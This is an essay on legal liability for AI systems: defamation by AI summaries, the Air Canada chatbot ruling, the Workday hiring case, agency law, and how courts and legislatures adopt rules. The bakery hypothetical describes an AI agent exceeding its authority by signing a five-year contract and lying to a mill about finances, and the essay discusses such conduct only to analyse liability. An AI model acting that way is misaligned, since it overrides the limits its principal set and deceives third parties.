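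On May 28, 2026, a court in Munich temporarily banned Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. One summary had described a publisher as running subscription scams under changing names, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026). The court held Google directly liable. English courts, by contrast, had held that Google was not responsible for search results it produced without human intervention, as a law professor pointed out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion that Daly (2024) joined. A search result shows what somebody else wrote, but an overview can contain a claim that appears in no source. American lawyers make a similar distinction when they argue that Section 230 does not protect claims that a chatbot makes up.

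The German court also found that the overviews had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them, according to Security Management. Google said it would appeal. The publishers had an easier task than Starbuck, since German law generally lets a claimant get an order stopping a false statement without proving fault, so the court need not decide what anyone knew. But such an order does not compensate the claimant for customers already lost.

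### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's advice came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that a traveler could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it gave no such refunds after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund the day before the flight home. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

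In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, the same kind of claim the Australian computer buyer had brought in 1980. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

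He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The decision binds no court. Neither side had a lawyer, and the airline did not explain its argument or provide the contract terms it relied on. Even so, the result seems sound. In the email discussion, the law professor Kelvin Low agreed that a business may use any technology to make statements but must answer for them if they are misleading. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that followed a fixed program.

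Rivers said much less about carelessness. Air Canada gave him no information about how its chatbot worked, and he based his finding that it had not taken reasonable care largely on the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it. A company with records of careful testing might do better. But Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another, whereas Cason thought readers should heed ChatGPT's warnings. The difference makes sense because Moffatt was asking the airline about its own policy, which it was in the best position to know.

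### Can software be someone's agent?

Air Canada's argument would have been wrong even if a human employee had given the advice. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, can control how employees do it, and can insure against the harm.

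In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Agents can make contracts that bind their principals. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so on its view an "AI agent" is not legally an agent.

The obvious reason, that nobody can sue a program, is weaker than it looks. In 1928 a woman whose husband had injured her while driving for his employer came before Judge Cardozo. New York law did not then allow wives to sue their husbands for negligence, but Cardozo let her sue the employer because the husband had still driven carelessly.

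The larger problem is that an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that someone else has committed. Software cannot commit one because, unlike the husband, who had a duty to drive carefully, it has no legal duties to breach. A judge could get around this by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been careless. That would change the law, though no more than Cardozo changed it for Buick. The test would suit tasks that people also perform, but it would work less well for tasks that no employee could do, such as answering millions of people at once.

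Legislatures could also make some AI systems legal persons. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company for firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A victim could presumably sue such a firm, but that would help only if the firm had money or insurance.

### A hiring tool used by thousands of employers

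In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court avoided this problem by treating the software's vendor as the agent. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applications, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. His main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice hurts one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The federal discrimination statutes he relies on cover employers and employment agencies, but Workday would not have been his employer.

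In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, let the case proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Workday's customers had plausibly given it a traditional part of an employer's job, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. That made Workday their agent, and because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, applicants can sue Workday, though they cannot sue its software.

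Workday later argued that under California's employment statute it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed in June 2026. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Unlike vicarious liability, which holds an employer responsible for a worker's acts, this rule lets applicants sue a vendor that serves hundreds of employers.

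The applicants still have to prove discrimination, and they may struggle to get the evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because she found that Workday did not control it. But she ordered Workday to hand over certain reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

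In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a nationwide group suing over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject proposed classes that could include millions of people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence at both the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. Workday has separately argued that the federal age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts share, HR Dive reported.

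Workday's best argument is that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. Lin's theory depends on employers having delegated that choice to Workday. If recruiters at one company reject everyone with a low score and those at another ignore the scores, Workday might be an agent of the first company but not the second. That would make the theory hard to apply to thousands of employers in one lawsuit, though it would not defeat it.

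### A bakery and a five-year flour contract

Suppose a bakery tells an AI agent to buy enough flour for three months, but the agent signs a five-year contract with a mill at twice the market price. The bakery cannot escape the contract merely because no person read it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that lets programs form contracts without human review. But the Act does not settle every dispute over a program that did not follow its instructions.

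If the AI agent is a tool, the bakery is probably bound. It chose to send offers through the software, much as Air Canada chose to answer customers through a chatbot, and the mill could not see the instructions. The bakery could still argue that the mill knew the contract was a mistake. When both sides use software, a judge assessing that defense must decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote its software and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake.

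If the AI agent is like an employee, whether the bakery is bound depends on the agent's authority. The bakery had authorized only a three-month purchase, but it would still be bound if it had led the mill to believe that the agent could sign longer contracts. However, a mill that receives an order from a junior purchasing clerk for five years of flour at double the usual price should probably call the owner first. The bakery therefore has a defense that it would lack if the AI agent were a tool.

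In a contract dispute, the bakery is better off if the court treats its AI agent as an employee, but the analogies have the opposite effect if the agent does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Suppose the agent gets a low price by giving the mill false information about the bakery's finances. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the mill may have to prove that someone at the bakery was dishonest or careless, perhaps in choosing the software or failing to supervise it. If the court treats it as an employee, the bakery must pay even if it was careful.

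The employee analogy seems better in both situations. The mill can question a strange order before accepting it, so it is fair for the mill to bear some of the risk. It is less likely to detect a lie, and if an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer system, the stranger has no chance to question anything. But to apply the analogy to torts, judges would first have to accept that a business can be vicariously liable for something that cannot itself do wrong.

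Neither analogy helps the bakery recover its loss from the developer. A human clerk who ignored instructions would owe the bakery compensation, at least in theory. But the developer may have limited its liability in its terms of service, and a negligence claim would face the economic loss rule, which usually bars tort damages for purely financial harm. *Mobley* would not help much either. Lin could hold a vendor directly liable because discrimination statutes extend to an employer's agents, but no comparable statute makes a software company liable for the cost of the bakery's flour.

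## How fast do courts act, compared with legislatures?

A legislature could give the bakery a claim against its software's developer at any time, while a judge has to wait until a bakery sues. Courts addressed records and chatbots before legislatures did, but they have usually taken much longer to agree on a rule. A state legislature acted first on voice clones.

### Four dates for each technology

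The comparison needs four dates: when the technology went on sale, when a court first issued a reported ruling on the injury, when an appeal court settled the rule for its state, and when a legislature passed a statute changing what an injured person could claim. Numbers in parentheses are years since the technology went on sale.

| Technology | On sale | First reported ruling | Settled appellate rule | Statute |
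|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1839 | 1888, *Pollard*, England (49) | 1905, *Pavesich*, Georgia (66) | 1903, New York (64) |
| Recorded performances | about 1890 | 1937, *Waring*, Pennsylvania (47) | None nationally | 1971, Congress (81) |
| Voice imitation in advertising | 1922 | 1937, *Gardella*, New York (15) | 1988, *Midler*, California (66) | 1984, California, for a person's own voice only (62) |
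| Voice clones | about 2019 | 2025, *Lehrman*, New York (6) | None yet | 2024, Tennessee (5) |
| Chatbots | 2022 | 2024, *Walters*, Georgia (1) | None yet | 2025, California (3) |

Each interval depends on the starting date. The daguerreotype went on sale in 1839, but a photographer then needed a patient and willing sitter. If the count starts in 1888, when Kodak began selling a small camera that anyone could carry, the English court ruled that same year and New York legislated fifteen years later. Records did performers little harm until radio stations began playing them in the 1920s. Imitating a voice takes no machine, so the count for voice imitation starts in 1922, the year of what historians usually call the first paid radio commercial.

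The dates of first rulings also make courts look faster than they were. An early ruling may bind nobody outside the court that made it, and the injured person may lose. Gardella lost in 1937, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule for Midler until fifty-one years later. Walters got a ruling about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, but it only allowed him to continue a case that he later lost. Even the *Midler* rule is only a federal court's prediction of California law. Statute dates can mislead in the same way, since California's 1984 amendment did not help Midler and New York's 1903 statute did not cover voices until 1995.

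Still, chatbot cases have reached judges unusually fast. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, looks at cars, airplanes, radio, television and Tasers, and argues that few injured people sue over a new technology for a long time because they and their lawyers often do not know whether they have a claim. He also thinks early adopters have more trouble winning than people who are hurt once the technology has a mainstream audience. But ChatGPT had a mainstream audience almost immediately, and lawyers could borrow arguments from the suits against social media companies.

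Graham warns that the first cases may be unlike later ones and still set lasting rules. *Walters* may turn out to be an example, because the false summary had only one known reader. If other judges adopt the ruling's approach to disclaimers, it could hurt a company like Wolf River Electric, whose customers allegedly believed what they read.

### How a rule spreads from state to state

A state supreme court cannot bind courts in other states, so a new tort doctrine becomes national only if judges in one state after another adopt it. In *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, Canon and Baum (1981) traced 23 new doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They concluded that judge-made rules spread very differently from legislation, largely because courts depend on litigants to bring cases in which they can innovate. A judge who wants to adopt another court's doctrine may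 wait years for somebody to sue on the right facts, whereas a legislator can introduce a copy of another state's law at the next session.

That would explain why, in their data, courts in populous states innovated more, since more people bring more lawsuits. Harris (1985), in *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts*, suggests a less direct explanation. Growing states had more cases than their supreme courts could handle, so they let those courts choose which cases to hear, which gave the judges more time for the important ones.

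Harris also disagrees with Canon and Baum, who found no regional pattern in the order in which states adopted new doctrines. Harris examined more than 18,000 citations to other states' decisions, in 5,976 opinions written between 1870 and 1970, and found that courts cited each other more when many people had moved between their states. Both findings could be right, because a judge can cite a decision without adopting a new doctrine from it. Lutz, in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States*, followed eight tort doctrines and did find regional leaders, but they were mostly not the states whose legislatures led their regions.

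Courts created exceptions to the law on firing workers, and these spread at different speeds. American employers could once dismiss a worker for any reason or none. A California court made the first exception in 1959, for dismissals that offend public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to commit a crime. According to Bird and Smythe (2008), in *The Structure of American Legal Institutions and the Diffusion of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, this exception did not spread widely for another two decades. Between 1979 and 1994, 34 states adopted it, bringing the total to 43. A second exception holds employers to promises in their staff handbooks. Michigan's highest court adopted it in a highly publicized case in 1980, California followed a year later, and courts in 25 other states had done the same by 1986. Only 11 states adopted a third exception, which requires employers to act in good faith.

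Bird and Smythe tested what drove these adoptions using data on all fifty states from 1978 to 1999. They compared the influence of rulings from neighboring states and from states in the same census region, regional series of law reports, or federal circuit (a group of states that share a federal appeals court). Rulings from the same circuit generally mattered most, even though state courts made most of these decisions and the question was one of state law. Economic conditions had no statistically significant effect.

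A ruling from another court may prompt a fired worker to complain, convince a lawyer that the case is strong enough to take, or persuade a judge. If workers don't complain or lawyers don't take their cases, a doctrine can stall before any judge has rejected it.

The same researchers then studied strict liability for manufacturing defects, which California's Supreme Court adopted in *Greenman v. Yuba Power* (1963). *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012) follows the rule's spread until 1987 and again finds that the federal circuits mattered more than economic and political conditions. However, state courts were more willing to adopt the rule when one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature. An earlier version, *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, points out that this contradicts an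 economic theory. The theory predicts that judges will be bolder when the other branches are divided, presumably because divided politicians have more trouble overruling them.

If AI cases follow the same pattern, a state court ruling that extends *Midler* to clones should spread first among the western states in the Ninth Circuit, though not necessarily at a regular pace. Grasso (2025), in *Habitual offender sentencing and legal diffusion in state supreme courts*, studied how state courts borrowed New York's interpretations of laws that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. The borrowing showed neither the regional clusters nor the regular timing that researchers usually find in legislation.

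### Have legislatures become faster?

State legislatures have copied one another faster since 2000. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, analyzed 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. After one state passed a law, each state without it had about a 3 percent chance of passing it in a given year in the early decades, and about a 5 percent chance most recently. At a constant 3 percent chance per year, half of the remaining states would pass the law within about 23 years, compared with about 14 years at 5 percent.

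The acceleration is narrower than these averages suggest. More laws now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reach more than 20 has not grown. Since 2000, the best predictor of whether a state controlled by one party will adopt a law has been whether other states controlled by that party already have. Legislatures now copy their political allies more quickly, so an injured person's rights may depend more than before on which party controls the state.

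Meanwhile, judges may have slowed down. In a later article, *The Diffusion of Doctrinal Innovations in Tort Law* (2015), Graham described a trend toward stable common-law tort doctrine over the previous quarter-century. But judges can move fast when enough cases reach them, and few statutes have spread as quickly as the handbook exception did in the 1980s.

These figures do not support a direct comparison of how fast courts and legislatures act. DellaVigna and Kim start counting when the first state passes a law, so they leave out the years before any state acted. Their yearly rates also exclude laws that fewer than five states adopted. Studies of courts have a similar bias, since researchers tend to choose doctrines that many courts adopted.

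A reform that either institution could make allows a fairer comparison. Under an old common-law rule, a person whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident, however slightly, recovered nothing. *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform* (Best, 2007) counts 37 states that dropped this rule between 1969 and 1984. Legislatures did it in 26 of them and courts in 11, even though judges had made the rule. Mississippi's legislature had dropped it in 1910, 63 years before Florida's Supreme Court did.

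Courts and legislatures also chose different replacements. Ten of the 11 courts reduced an injured person's damages in proportion to that person's share of the blame, as most scholars recommended. Twenty-two of the 26 legislatures did the same but gave nothing to anyone who was mostly to blame. Suppose a cyclist suffers $10,000 in losses and a jury finds her 60 percent responsible. She would receive $4,000 under the courts' usual version and nothing under the legislatures'. Best finds the legislatures' version hard to defend as fair, because a driver who was 60 percent responsible would still pay only part of the loss.

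Workload, as well as concern for accident victims, may have influenced when judges adopted comparative negligence. *Appellate Caseload and the Switch to Comparative Negligence* finds that states switched sooner when their appeal courts' workload was growing faster, and that some judges thought the new rule would reduce appeals.

### When a statute overrules the judge

A statute may confirm, narrow or reverse a rule made by judges. Congress took less than nine months to reverse a 1995 ruling on online libel.

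In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy. The judge could compare Prodigy to a newspaper, which is responsible for the libels it prints because editors choose its contents, or to a bookseller, who usually is not responsible unless he knows or has reason to know about the libel. In 1991 a federal judge had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not review the material in question before it appeared, as a bookseller. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, treated Prodigy as a newspaper because it screened messages for offensive words, appointed people to enforce its rules and advertised that it controlled what appeared on its boards.

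Each comparison was reasonable, but together they gave companies a reason not to moderate, because a service that removed some abuse risked liability for whatever it missed and would have been safer removing nothing. An appeal court might have corrected this, but the parties ended the case first. Congress passed Section 230 instead, and President Clinton signed it in February 1996. The congressional report on the bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision the section would overrule.

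Section 230 went much further than that. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read it to protect a service even after someone had complained about defamatory posts, although a bookseller in the same position could have been liable. A trial judge's ruling that bound no other court had helped produce a nationwide immunity, and plaintiffs like K.G.M. have had to design their lawsuits around it. New York's legislators had moved about as quickly as Congress after Abigail Roberson lost her case. Both times, legislators had a single unpopular decision to reverse, and scattered settlements and preliminary rulings don't give them anything so definite.

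In 1987, Montana's legislature required employers to have good cause for dismissing anyone who had finished a probationary period, giving workers more protection than most courts had. But it also limited compensation for lost pay to four years and abolished most common-law claims over dismissals.

### What the new statutes change

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, confirms and extends *Midler*. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and defines "voice" to include a simulation. A little-known voice actor, who would probably lose under *Midler*, could therefore sue. The Act also covers companies that distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. A general speech generator may not be covered by that provision, because its maker can point to many other uses.

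New York has legislated piece by piece. In 2021, it protected dead performers against digital replicas. Since January 2025, a performer is not bound by a contract term that lets a company use a replica for work the performer would have done in person, if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union. This helps voice actors who agreed to overly broad terms, but Lehrman complained that he had never agreed to a clone. Since June 2026, New York advertisers must also disclose any AI-made performer they knowingly use.

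A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right against unauthorized replicas of their voice or appearance and require online platforms to remove replicas after a complaint. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025, and it does not appear to have passed. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The 2025 version would displace some state claims over replicas in films, songs and similar works, but preserve claims that state law already recognized at the start of 2025. That exception might preserve the *Midler* tort, though the parties would argue about whether the tort already covered voice clones at that date.

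Congress has passed one narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not let victims sue for damages, so those who want compensation from xAI still depend on older law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This confirms what the Canadian tribunal told Air Canada. The law does not create a duty of care, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. If the bakery argued that its agent acted alone, the mill could cite AB 316 in response, but it would still have to show that the bakery had broken an existing rule.

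The European Union has gone furthest by defining software, including AI, as a product in its new Product Liability Directive. This settles by legislation the question that Judge Conway could answer only for part of one app. The Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial software update counts as a new release under the Directive's preamble.

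The Directive does not require an injured person to prove carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The Directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which Judge Cote, in the DraftKings case, thought American product liability law did not cover. The bakery could not claim for its flour, because only individuals can claim. The European Commission proposed the Directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so even a legislature that started early needed more than four years to put a rule into effect.

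### Could Congress displace the states' rules?

Some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself cancel those laws, so the task force has to persuade judges to block them.

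A new attempt followed in June 2026, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require audits of leading AI companies twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law. They compete with dozens of others (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

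Whether such a law would also displace judge-made rules depends on its wording. The Supreme Court has read similar clauses in different ways. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from having their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment. The Court held that those words did not cover common-law claims, so a man whose wife was killed by an unguarded propeller could sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones. The Court held that this word included common-law duties, so a patient injured when a catheter burst could not sue.

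Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the June draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so claims like Garcia's would probably survive. AB 316 is at greater risk because it singles out people who develop AI, though it also covers those who only use it. The Senate's duty of care could affect injured people more than either. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does if it left state tort law in place, but would have no claim if it replaced state tort law and only the government could enforce it.

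## Do separate rulings add up to coherent law?

If Congress leaves tort law to the states, hundreds of judges will make the rules on harm from AI, each deciding one dispute at a time. No single judge is responsible for whether those rules fit together. But some economists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s that common law improves as cases accumulate. They usually measure improvement by efficiency. A rule is efficient in this sense if it leads people to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent and to skip those that cost more.

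### Why bad rules might wear out

In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest each proposed that inefficient legal rules tend to disappear even if judges don't aim for efficiency. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) explains that the argument depends on which disputes people settle. An inefficient rule wastes money, either on accidents that could have been prevented cheaply or on precautions that cost too much. The people who bear that waste have more reason to go to court instead of settling than people living under a good rule. Each case gives a judge a chance to replace the inefficient rule, while good rules last longer because they are challenged less often.

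Suppose that in any year there is a 20 percent chance that someone challenges a bad rule and a 5 percent chance that someone challenges a good one, and that judges choose between the two rules by tossing a coin. The bad rule then has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each year and the good one a 2.5 percent chance, so in the long run the good rule is in force about 80 percent of the time. This happens only because people challenge the bad rule more often, and the coin tosses will still occasionally bring it back.

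The theory depends on people challenging bad rules more often than good ones, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that they don't necessarily do so. Settlements can also interfere, because a company that expects to face the same claim many times can pay off the plaintiffs who might win a damaging precedent and fight the ones with weak cases. The settlement with Megan Garcia, whatever its motive, kept Judge Conway's order from reaching an appeals court.

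### A dog, a playground and two judges

Gennaioli and Shleifer wanted to know whether the law could improve if judges were openly biased. In their model, some judges favor dog owners, others favor people whom dogs bite, and the rest are impartial. An unleashed dog has bitten someone, and the right ruling depends on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place was. Each has a value from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. The owner should have used a leash, and so should pay, if the two values add up to at least 1. The owner of a gentle dog should pay for a bite on a playground, but the owner of a vicious dog should not pay for one in an empty forest.

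The first case raises only the question of aggressiveness, so the judge can set a cutoff only for that. An impartial judge who thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad will set it at 0.5. This rule is wrong in a quarter of all cases. Half of those mistakes make owners pay when they shouldn't, and half leave victims without damages they should get.

Later, a second judge hears a case about a gentle dog on a playground. The judge must respect the precedent but can distinguish it, which means accepting the old rule while holding that another fact, crowding, also matters. An impartial judge would make owners of gentle dogs liable only where crowding is above 0.75, and owners of aggressive dogs liable where it is above 0.25. The new rule gives the wrong answer in only an eighth of cases.

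A judge who minds mistakes against owners three times as much as mistakes against victims would set those cutoffs at 0.875 and 0.375. Victims would then wrongly lose in about 14 percent of cases, slightly more than under the original rule, and owners would wrongly pay in fewer than 2 percent. The total error rate would still fall from 25 percent to about 16 percent, because the biased judge has brought in a relevant fact.

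In the model, judges who favor owners are as common as judges who favor victims. Across the paths the law might take, their biases tend to cancel out, while the gain in accuracy remains. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo Theorem, because Cardozo wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". The theorem holds if judges can change the law without much effort. Some disagreement among judges even helps, because a judge who is content with an old rule may not bother to refine it.

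Under the theorem, the law improves on average but may still not be good. It reaches the best available rule only if every judge is impartial, changing the law takes little effort, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A bad first rule also does lasting damage because later judges have to build on it. If judges overrule precedents instead of distinguishing them, they add no new facts, and the law swings back and forth with their preferences.

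The model also assumes that judges can tell which facts are relevant. For sixty years before *MacPherson*, New York's judges distinguished earlier cases by how dangerous products such as boilers and coffee urns were, and it's hard to argue that each distinction made the law more accurate.

### Leaking windows and 461 appeals

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested the optimistic view on real decisions. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop that view. Andrei Shleifer had co-written the dog-bite model, and Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had suggested in 1973 that the common law tends toward efficiency.

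They studied the economic loss rule, which usually bars tort damages for financial loss unless the claimant has also suffered injury or property damage. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of reinstalling them unless the water also ruins something else, such as the furniture. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), which gave the rule its modern form for defective products, a truck with bad brakes overturned without hurting the buyer. The California Supreme Court held that he could recover his repair costs and lost profits only under the seller's warranty.

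The main argument for the rule is that buyers and sellers can decide in their contract who bears such losses, and that they know their business better than a judge does. Posner had applied the rule in 1990, calling tort law "a superfluous and inapt tool" for purely commercial disputes. A judge could reject the bakery's claim against its software developer for the overpriced flour on the same grounds.

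Niblett and colleagues read 461 state appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 on the rule in construction disputes and recorded whether each court had applied the rule or made an exception. Nearly all states accept some exceptions, such as fraud and damage to other property. The researchers called an exception "idiosyncratic" if other courts had rejected it in similar cases. For example, Colorado's highest court let a homeowners' association sue a builder in tort in 2005, although a Utah appeal court had rejected such a suit on similar facts four years earlier.

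Exceptions of every kind should have become rarer if the courts were converging on a strict rule, but only idiosyncratic ones should have if they were converging on a rule with a few standard exceptions. Construction was a good industry to study because it works much the same way everywhere and had changed little, so there was no obvious reason for a good rule in Denver to be a bad one in Salt Lake City.

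The courts applied the rule in about 63 percent of the cases, a standard exception in 25 percent and an idiosyncratic exception in 12 percent. For the first two decades, exceptions became rarer, and by the mid-1990s the idiosyncratic ones had fallen to about 10 percent. Niblett and colleagues admit that if they had written the article then, they would have reported that the law had converged. But idiosyncratic exceptions became more common over the next ten years. Other courts had already considered and rejected these exceptions, so the judges were not experimenting with new ideas.

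The states also differed widely. New York courts made exceptions in 16 percent of their cases and California courts in 53 percent. California's rate was falling, while Florida's was rising. In 1999, Florida's Supreme Court let a home buyer sue an engineer who had missed structural defects, although lower courts in the state had rejected similar claims. The researchers could not explain the differences between states by region, economic growth, judges' ideology or how each state chose its judges.

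Experience did help, since courts used idiosyncratic exceptions less often after a state's first ten cases. But most of the increase after 1997 came from states that had already decided at least ten cases, so experience alone did not settle the law.

Part of the pattern came from plaintiffs' lawyers, who alleged negligence less often and fraud or misrepresentation more often as courts accepted the economic loss rule. This led to more standard exceptions. Sympathy for weaker parties may explain some of the idiosyncratic ones. Courts made them in about 18 percent of cases in which a weaker party, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger one, but in only 7 percent of cases between two strong parties. However, the rate was also 18 percent when a strong party sued a weak one, which makes sympathy a less convincing explanation, though there were only 34 such cases.

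These results count more heavily against Rubin and Priest's theory than against the dog-bite model. If litigation gradually eliminates bad rules, 35 years of it should have brought Colorado and Utah law closer together. In the dog-bite model, each state's law depends on where its first judge started, so two states can both improve without agreeing. The study cannot show whether the exceptions made the law more accurate, because a decision that looks inconsistent may rest on facts the judges did not mention. But at least one judge dissented in 19 percent of cases with an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9 percent of cases with a standard one. If unmentioned facts had justified the idiosyncratic exceptions, the dissenters, who sat on the same court, should have been able to see them.

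### Is the economic loss rule typical?

One doctrine in one industry cannot represent all of tort law. Niblett and colleagues chose a rule on the border between contract and tort, where judges have good reasons to disagree, and they expect less controversial doctrines to converge faster. Even with this rule, 88 percent of the decisions fit the rule and its standard exceptions, so a lawyer could usually predict the result. The study's search also missed many early decisions that did not mention the rule by name, though this affects the figures for the 1970s and 1980s more than the later rise.

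Abraham, in *Stable Divisions of Authority* (2009), is more optimistic about tort law in general. He thinks most differences between states shrink over several decades, as they did after *MacPherson* and after California adopted strict liability for defective products. But he also finds disagreements that show no sign of ending.

Some doctrines stopped spreading. In 1980 California allowed people harmed before birth by the drug DES to sue its manufacturers even if they could not prove which company made the pills their mothers took. Each company would pay according to its share of the market. A few states followed, but the idea works only if the companies' products are chemically identical and cause an illness that nothing else causes, and few products meet both conditions.

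Other disagreements persist because judges want different things. Nine states require landowners to take reasonable care toward anyone on their land, while judges in others still think trespassers deserve much less protection. Courts also differ in how much complexity they will tolerate. In one case, a doctor's failure to diagnose cancer reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. The court let the claim proceed even though the patient would probably have died anyway. Abraham suspects that courts in other states reject such claims largely because they fear endless arguments about percentages, and because the same logic could extend to almost any accident.

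One of these lasting disagreements directly affects chatbots. Abraham thinks that judges who test a design by consumers' expectations and judges who look for a reasonable safer alternative have different values and will not agree soon. California lets plaintiffs such as Adam Raine's parents use either test. Even if every state decided that ChatGPT was a product, parents with identical evidence could win in California and lose in another state.

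Courts could still make the economic loss rule more consistent. Sharkey suggests that they first ask whether the parties had a chance to bargain over the loss or were strangers. Judges would then follow a contract's terms on risk and use tort law for losses that fall on outsiders. Some courts have adopted this distinction in disputes over stolen credit card data, where overlapping contracts connect banks, shops and card networks. This approach would probably leave the bakery with whatever its contract with the developer allowed, but it would help someone with no contract whose bank account an AI agent had emptied.

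### Frightened horses and a radio script

Studies of convergence begin once judges have a doctrine to disagree about. Graham's study of tort law and new technology examines how such doctrines start, and it gives more reason for concern. Three of the five recurring patterns he identifies are that few people sue early on, early adopters struggle to win, and unusual first cases set lasting rules. He adds that judges choose analogies because two things look alike, and that these analogies age badly. Judges also struggle to separate a technology's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it.

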